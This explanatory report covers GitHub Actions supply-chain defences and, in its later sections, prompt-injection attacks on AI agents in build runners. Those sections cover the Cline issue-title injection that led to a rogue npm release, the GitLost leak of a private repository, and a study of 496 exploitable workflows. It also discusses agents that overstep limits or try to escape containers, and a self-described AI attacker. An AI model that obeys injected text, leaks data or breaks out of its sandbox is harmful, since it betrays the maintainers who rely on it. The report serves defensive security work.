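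To test Granite's security, the researchers copied eight well-known projects into their own GitHub organisation and altered one action in each of ten jobs. One altered action approved and merged a pull request in a copy of the graphics library three.js. Another dismissed security alerts in a copy of Node.js. All ten attacks worked on the ordinary runner and failed under Granite. Seven of them also tried to get around Granite, for example by reusing an identifier that an earlier step had left on disk. The researchers designed each of these seven attempts to test a protection they had already built, so an outsider might think of a way around Granite that they did not.

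Two of the ten attacks tried to steal secrets, including a key for an AI service, by misusing permission to write to the repository. Granite blocked that misuse, but it does not protect stored secrets, personal access tokens or OIDC credentials. It also forwards traffic to sites other than GitHub without inspecting it. An attacker who had sent the same key to an outside server would probably have succeeded.

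Granite makes it harder for a step to read secrets meant for other steps, because it blocks access to the memory of the runner's own processes, which the altered tj-actions code relied on reading. This protection has to cover every such process, and AWS missed one when it earlier tried something similar in CodeBuild. Moazen and colleagues tested Granite's protection only for the GITHUB_TOKEN.

A hostile step can also change a file that a later step commits with its own, legitimate permission. Granite cannot detect that the commit includes the hostile step's change.

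Granite slows workflow steps slightly. They took 7.9% longer on average when it enforced a policy and 16.5% longer in observation mode, mostly because requests to GitHub made an extra stop and, during observation, Granite also wrote records. A greater obstacle is that Granite cannot run on GitHub's hosted machines. A small public project would have to operate its own runners, which GitHub advises against, and discard each one after a single job.

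### Why a firewall belongs outside the machine

Egress control limits which outside addresses a runner can contact, so it can stop a credential from leaving the runner even after an attacker's code has read it.

Steps on a hosted Linux runner have administrator rights, so hostile code can try to stop a firewall that runs on the same machine or change its rules. If the firewall runs outside the virtual machine, an attacker who controls everything inside must still send data through it. To switch it off, they would have to break out of the virtual machine or take over an account that can change the firewall's policy.

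GitHub promised a firewall of this kind in its March 2026 roadmap and said it would hold even if an attacker gained full control of the runner. Owners would be able to restrict types of web request as well as addresses. Test jobs need to download packages from a registry but not publish them, so a rule that allows only downloads could let the tests run and prevent hostile code from uploading a malicious package version from that machine.

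GitHub already let some customers place hosted runners inside their own networks on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the customers' existing rules on outgoing traffic control the runners from outside (GitHub, 2024).

Other companies sell egress control for build jobs. Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, announced that the company's Harden-Runner product could now also block outgoing connections on GitHub's macOS and Windows machines. He argued that the past year's most damaging attacks, including GhostAction, all depended on such a connection. But GhostAction's attacker wrote the workflow that stole the secrets, and would have left out any protection that a project adds to each workflow separately. To stop such an attack, a firewall would have to apply to every job, whatever its workflow file contains.

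### GitHub as the way out

Even a firewall that nobody can disable has to let the runner contact GitHub, because the job gets its instructions from GitHub and sends its log there. Namespace, which provides runners, says in *Changelog #16* that its egress filter permits the necessary GitHub addresses by default.

Attackers have repeatedly used that opening to leak secrets through logs, comments and commits to the victims' own repositories. Hostile code could also carry a token for the attacker's account and upload the secrets to a repository there. A rule based on the site's address cannot distinguish this from a normal upload, because both go to GitHub.

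One way to narrow the opening is to examine each request and not just its destination, as Granite's controller does by decrypting the runner's traffic with GitHub. But the controller withholds the job's token only from requests that a step has no permission to make, and every job must be able to write to its log. If the repository is public, anyone can read what hostile code writes to the log.

Egress control is therefore most useful against attackers who send credentials to other sites. It is unknown how many thefts it would prevent overall. Fares and colleagues excluded Harden-Runner and similar products from their comparison because they wanted tools that work without running the job, and Moazen and colleagues treated egress control as a separate defence.

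### What GitHub has released

GitHub's roadmap planned the first public version of the firewall for six to nine months later, between September and December 2026. By 28 July, an early version in technical preview recorded outgoing connections but did not yet block them. These records can help an owner decide which addresses to allow, or help investigators after a theft, but they don't stop a credential from leaving the runner.

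This firewall is different from the package firewall that GitHub (2026) released as a preview on 20 October, which checks what a runner downloads. The package firewall can refuse packages that are very new or that GitHub's database lists as malicious, which helps keep hostile code out. Only customers of GitHub Enterprise Cloud, the company's hosted service for large organisations, can use it, and they have to configure their runners to send package requests through it.

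In the roadmap, GitHub also announced scoped secrets, which would tie a credential to particular branches, environments or workflow files. It promised that modified or unexpected workflows would not receive the credential. Permission to change code would also no longer include permission to manage secrets.

If this works as promised, it would have stopped Gheist, whose attacker added a new workflow that requested every secret. It would help less against an attacker who changes only a script that the approved workflow calls. Khan and Stawinski did this at PyTorch on a new branch, so a limit on branches would have stopped them but a limit on workflow files would not. In the wfx-loot campaign, some of the altered scripts were on the default branch, where neither limit would help. Owners can already get much of the benefit by storing a secret in an environment restricted to the main branch.

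GitHub had planned to preview scoped secrets within six months. Its Actions announcements up to late September include the execution protections from the same roadmap, but not scoped secrets or a firewall that blocks traffic. GitHub does not appear to have released either since. Scoped secrets therefore seem to be late, but the firewall is not due until the end of December.

### Searching logs after the job

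On 9 November 2026, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a tool that searches workflow logs for secrets. When a run finishes, the tool looks for text in the formats that known companies use for their credentials. It adds any matches to the repository's list of alerts and checks whether some types of credentials still work. The alert remains even if someone later deletes the log.

Log scanning is best suited to accidental leaks, such as a command that prints an access token in an error message. Aqua Security found many such leaks in Travis CI's old logs. But GitHub's tool doesn't search logs from before the owner turned it on. It also skips passwords without a recognisable format, such as the registry password in the earlier pwn request example, and companies can't yet use it to search for their own formats.

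It will probably miss most deliberate thefts as well. Attackers usually encode secrets before printing them, which hides the format the tool looks for. The search also starts only after the run has finished, and Gheist's program downloaded each log and deleted the run within seconds. During the preview, GitHub sends no notification about these alerts, so an owner who doesn't check the list won't know there is anything to replace.

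The preview is also limited to Enterprise Cloud customers who pay for GitHub's security products, and it is off by default. Small open-source projects, whose logs anyone can read, do not have access to it.

### Which condition each defence addresses

The table shows which of the three conditions for a leak each defence acts on. "Measured" means researchers have tested the defence's effect on workflows or attacks, and "argued" means the case for it rests on its design or on past incidents.

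| Defence | Untrusted code or text | Credential within reach | Way out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Find some openings | Find some excessive permissions | No effect | Measured for detection, not for prevention |
| Lockfiles | Keep out code from moved tags | No effect | No effect | Argued |
| Default block of `pull_request_target` | Stops outsiders from starting these jobs | No effect on other jobs | No effect | Argued |
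| Package firewall | Refuses suspicious packages | No effect | No effect | Argued |
| Granite | No effect | Limits the GITHUB_TOKEN for each step | Blocks some writes to GitHub | Measured by its developers in ten attacks |
| OIDC credentials | No effect | Replace stored credentials with short-lived ones | No effect | Argued |
| Scoped secrets | No effect | Would withhold secrets from other branches and workflows | No effect | Argued, apparently unreleased |
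| Egress firewall | No effect | No effect | Blocks addresses that the owner has not allowed | Argued |
| Log scanning | No effect | No effect | Reports some leaks afterwards | Argued |

GitHub announced lockfiles in the same roadmap as scoped secrets and the firewall, and made them generally available about seven months later. The next time an attacker moves a popular tag, researchers could compare projects that had adopted lockfiles with similar projects that had not.

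## Experiments and incidents with AI agents in build runners

Many projects now use AI agents to sort bug reports, review pull requests or propose fixes. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which commands to run and which tools to use. Agents use the same runners as ordinary builds, often with access to the same credentials. Attackers have to get an ordinary job to execute something they wrote, such as a Makefile or a command hidden in a pull request title, but they can attack an agent with a request in plain English. A job that runs an agent may therefore be unsafe even if it never fetches or executes a stranger's code.

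### From code to instructions

Suppose the maintainers of a small library want an agent to label new issues, GitHub's name for bug reports and similar requests. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one. The workflow starts whenever that happens and includes this step:

```yaml
- uses: example/ai-agent@v1
  with:
    prompt: |
      Choose a label for this issue.
      Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
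```

GitHub inserts the title into the prompt and passes the prompt to the agent, which sends it to a language model on an AI company's servers. The model replies with a command, and the agent runs it on the runner and sends back the result. This repeats until the model reports that the task is done.

An issue title like "Crash when the file is empty" describes a bug for the model to label. In a prompt injection, a stranger writes instructions in the title, and the model may follow them instead of labeling the issue because it receives the title and the maintainers' instructions as one piece of text. The damage depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only pick one of three labels may pick the wrong one, but an agent that can run shell commands may give the stranger as much access as a pwn request would.

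Passing the title through an environment variable, the usual fix for script injection, doesn't help here. The model has to read the title to choose a label, and language models don't separate instructions from data as strictly as a shell does.

### A study of 13,392 workflows

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) named this weakness agentic workflow injection in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They define it as occurring when text that an outsider controls on GitHub enters an AI system's input and influences what the system or a later step does with the workflow's permissions. The text can take effect through the agent's own tools (prompt-to-agent injection), or it can influence the model's reply, which an ordinary script then acts on (prompt-to-script injection).

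The researchers first catalogued 1,033 actions listed or described as AI tools. For each, they recorded which inputs become prompts, which outputs contain model-generated text, and whether the action can check who started it. Only 21 of the actions could do this check. A language model did most of the classification, and its answers matched the researchers' on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions.

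Their program, TaintAWI, then marks any text an outsider could have written and follows it through a workflow's variables, steps and jobs. Like Argus, it looks for a path from that text to something dangerous, but it also marks everything the model writes in reply to a prompt containing marked text. It reports a weakness if marked text reaches an agent with tools, or if a marked reply reaches a command that can change something. It drops the report if a check keeps outsiders from starting the job. An instruction telling the model to ignore prompt injection does not count as a check, because the model reads it alongside the attack.

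In OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex, one job gave Codex the title and text of each new issue and asked for suitable labels. The job's settings let anyone start it. A second job read the labels from Codex's reply and applied them. A stranger's issue could therefore influence both the agent and the labels. The second job's script handled the reply as data, so a stranger could probably do nothing worse through that job than cause a wrong label.

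TaintAWI examined 13,392 workflows that used AI actions in 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, text from an outsider could reach something the program classified as dangerous, but in 362 of those an effective check blocked it. The researchers reviewed the remaining 519 by hand and confirmed that 496 were exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows examined. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because 13 of 400 sampled reports that only other scanners had made were real cases.

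"Exploitable" covers a wide range of harm. In 391 of the cases the workflow could change something on GitHub, perhaps only by adding a comment, and 307 involved running shell commands or tools. The study does not count how many of the jobs had a credential worth stealing, and it relies on reading the workflows rather than attacking them.

### Most of the cases involved no agent

The confirmed cases were unevenly spread across the actions.

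| Action | Can check who started it | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Cases per 100 workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2 |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8 |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8 |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7 |
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4 |

GitHub's ai-inference, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the cases, sends a prompt to a model and returns the text. It isn't an agent and cannot run commands itself. The danger came from the scripts that used its replies. The study is therefore stronger evidence about careless handling of a model's output than about agents with tools, which were involved in 103 cases.

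Built-in checks probably explain part of the difference between the actions. Anthropic's claude-code-action has by far the most users and the lowest rate, and owners have to change a setting before people without write access can start it. Projects also use the actions for different purposes. Many workflows with ai-inference summarise issues from the public, so the public has to be able to trigger them.

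GitHub also contributed to the problem with a template that other projects copied. The template asked a model to summarise each new issue, then posted the summary with this command:

```
gh issue comment $ISSUE_NUMBER --body '${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}'
```

An apostrophe in the reply ended the quotation early, so a summary containing "doesn't" could have broken the command by accident, and a stranger who influenced the wording could have added a command of their own. This is script injection through a language model's output. The usual fix works at this step, and GitHub applied it in late February 2026 by putting the reply in an environment variable. Wang and colleagues still found the old version in 93 other workflows.

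### What the maintainers did

Of the 496 cases, 153 were already public but unfixed, and 343 were new. The researchers prioritised 187 of the new ones in repositories that showed signs of use. For 102 of these, they found no private way to report a security problem, so they asked the maintainers to provide one. They sent full reports for the other 85 and had received 26 responses by publication. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases, and OpenAI and Google had acknowledged one each. Google also corrected its workflow, an official example that more than 100 projects had adopted in some form.

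The response rate was 31%, and none of the recorded responses rejected a finding. The owners who didn't respond may have disagreed, not seen the report or abandoned the project. Owners were much less receptive when Ma and colleagues sent them patches for old release branches.

The researchers advise maintainers to restrict who can start these jobs and to accept only replies from a fixed list, such as the project's existing labels. They also suggest putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a limited command. This keeps the stranger's words separate from the maintainers' instructions, which may help the model treat them differently. The agent still reads those words, so this should not replace limits on what it can do.

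### Cline: from an issue title to a published package

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, a coding assistant with more than five million installations, added an agent to sort the project's GitHub issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent's workflow by opening an issue. The workflow put the issue's title in the prompt and let the agent run shell commands. According to Khan, the maintainers had restricted the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, and the only other secret in the job was the key for the AI model.

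Khan tested the workflow in a copy of the repository. He wrote an issue title that led the agent to install a package in every attempt, and the package's installation script ran his code. The model could not evaluate the script before it ran, because npm ran it automatically during installation.

An attacker could then poison the cache to get from this job to the one that published Cline's nightly test versions, and steal its publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish production versions, so requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases and keeping the cache out of the production job did not protect users.

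Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting a substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow the same day. Two days later the company told him it had revoked all its old publishing tokens and found no unauthorised releases.

On 17 February someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program to npm. It installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers but left Cline's own program unchanged. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the version was available for about eight hours. Cline then admitted to Khan that it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. With trusted publishing, Cline would have had no long-lived npm token to overlook. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records Cline's statements that OpenClaw was not malicious and that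 Cline had found no evidence of exposed user data.

Cline's messages confirm the exposed token and the unauthorised release, but not how the thief first got in. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route but says he cannot be sure. He had noticed nightly release jobs failing between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of his public tool Cacheract, so the thief may have had the token before Khan published anything. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the workflow by then, but the thief needed only the token to publish the release.

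### Keeping credentials away from the agent

Khan advised Cline to remove the agent's shell access and its ability to edit files. That suits an agent that sorts issues, but an agent that fixes code needs both. It can instead run commands in an environment with no credentials.

GitHub designed its Agentic Workflows system this way. Maintainers describe a task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into an ordinary workflow. GitHub released a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026). *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) dates the full release to 28 October.

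GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The system therefore divides the work among several components, most of them in separate containers or jobs.

| Component | What it does | Credentials it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads the task, runs commands and proposes changes | Neither the model key nor a GitHub token |
| Proxy | Adds the key to the agent's requests to the AI model | The model key |
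| Gateway | Answers the agent's requests to read from GitHub | The tokens for GitHub and other tools |
| Detection job | Has a second AI agent check the proposed changes | Nothing that can write to the repository |
| Write job | Applies the changes that pass | A token for that type of change |

The system also applies fixed rules to the proposed changes. For example, an owner can limit the agent to three pull requests, and the system removes secrets and unapproved links from the text. Owners can also require a person's approval before the write job starts.

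If Cline's agent had run in such a system, an issue title might still have led it to install a hostile package. But the package's code would have run in a container without the model key, and it should not have been able to reach the cache token in the runner's memory.

Hostile code in the agent's container can still use the model key without seeing it, by sending its own requests through the proxy. GitHub's claim on the project's website that the agent "never sees" the tokens "and cannot leak them" does not rule out this use. GitHub warns owners in its *Security Architecture* not to rely on the proxy to tell such requests from the agent's. A default spending cap of $10 per run should keep the cost low.

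The agent can contact only domains the owner has allowed. The firewall that enforces this runs in another container on the same virtual machine, so an agent that escaped its own container might be able to disable it. Owners can now put the agent in its own small virtual machine, which should be harder to escape. Restricting the agent to listed domains still leaves the weakness described earlier for egress control, because a site that a job needs for downloads may also accept uploads.

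The detection job looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, according to GitHub's *Threat Detection*. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks, and it reads output that a stranger may have influenced. A request that manipulated the agent might therefore also manipulate the detection job. The fixed rules and separate tokens are probably more reliable because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

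These protections apply only if the owner keeps the standard structure. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that they do not cover custom jobs or write permissions that an owner grants directly.

### GitLost: a test of the new design

In July 2026, during the public preview of GitHub's agent system, the security company Noma showed how an agent could leak private data without a write token. The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow's agent could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a comment in reply.

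Researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive. Among other things, it asked for the contents of the README file in a private repository. An AI agent fetched the file and posted it in a public comment. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that adding the word "Additionally" got the request past GitHub's safeguards.

In Noma's case, the agent used its read permission, and the system then posted a type of comment the owner had allowed. Noma did not break out of the agent's container or obtain a credential. Read-only access prevents changes to a repository but does not keep its contents secret. Private code may also contain credentials, as GitHub believed npm's private code did in 2022.

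Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to configuration. This seems right, because the job's own GITHUB_TOKEN could not have read another private repository, so the owner must have supplied a broader token. Noma's research lead said an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but the workflow also needed a person or an automatic rule to assign that issue.

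Code could prevent this leak by blocking public posts from any run that has read a private repository, whatever the model decides. The Next Web relays Noma's view that no code change can fix the flaw, but that is true only of prompt injection in general. In March GitHub promised controls based on whether data is public or private, and Rojas reports that the October release includes a way to prevent leaks between repositories. Noma ran its test before that release, so the results provide little evidence of how well the new protection works.

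The test also covered only one workflow. GitHub explains the design of Agentic Workflows in detail but doesn't report how often attacks on it succeed. Moazen and colleagues ran ten working attacks against Granite, and a similar trial of Agentic Workflows would be more informative than another single demonstration.

### How closely an agent resembles a build job

GitHub treats agents as an extension of its build service, and the incidents so far support the comparison. At Cline, once an issue title had manipulated the agent, the rest was an ordinary attack on a build system, involving a shared cache and a token that had too many permissions and that Cline failed to revoke. The three conditions for a leak apply to agents unchanged. At Cline and in Noma's test, owners had also given agents more access than the task needed, so no one had to break a runner's isolation.

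The remedies are similar too. Agentic Workflows uses GitHub Security Lab's split between an unprivileged and a privileged workflow, with the agent in the unprivileged part and its proposed changes handled in the privileged part. It has the same weakness as the original split, because the privileged part may trust a result that a stranger has influenced.

One objection to the comparison is that an agent chooses its own actions. A maintainer can read an ordinary workflow to work out which permissions and websites it needs, or record a few runs as Granite does. An agent may run different commands for every issue, so past runs are a poorer guide, and owners may allow too much to keep it from failing. Testing is also less conclusive. Cline's agent followed Khan's instructions every time, while the AI reviewer at Ambient Code refused hackerbot-claw's, but an attacker who is refused can reword the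 request and try again.

This objection is weaker when an agent is compared with a job that tests strangers' pull requests. Such a job is just as unpredictable, because a contributor can put any command in a Makefile. Build services therefore assume the code is malicious and withhold credentials, and the same approach works for an agent. But a test job can often run without any secrets, while an agent usually needs access to a paid AI model and some way to propose changes in order to be useful.

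The more serious difference is that an agent might pursue a goal its operator did not intend, even without input from a stranger. All the leaks described so far began with an attacker or an accident. Limits on who can start a job, filters on incoming text and approval for new contributors would not stop an agent that misbehaved on its own.

GitHub's engineers write that agents are "determined to accomplish their tasks by any means" and may try to break out of the limits placed on them, though they give no examples or numbers. A compiler that lacks a permission stops with an error, but an agent may look for another way to finish the job. It would often have a flaw to exploit, since Datadog Security Labs reported in June 2026 that 38% of organisations had a workflow with a script injection or dangerous trigger problem. An attacker called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an AI agent,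 had already exploited such flaws.

Containers, separate tokens and network limits work the same way whether a stranger has misled the agent or the agent is acting on its own, which is a good reason to rely on them. A second AI agent is a less certain safeguard because it may have the same tendencies if it is built on the same model.

Past attacks on build runners also provide little evidence about whether these barriers would stop an agent that tried to escape. The attackers seldom had to attack a runner's isolation, because a carelessly configured trigger or a stored token gave them an easier way to get the credentials. If owners remove those easier ways, a capable agent seeking more access would have to attack the container or virtual machine itself.
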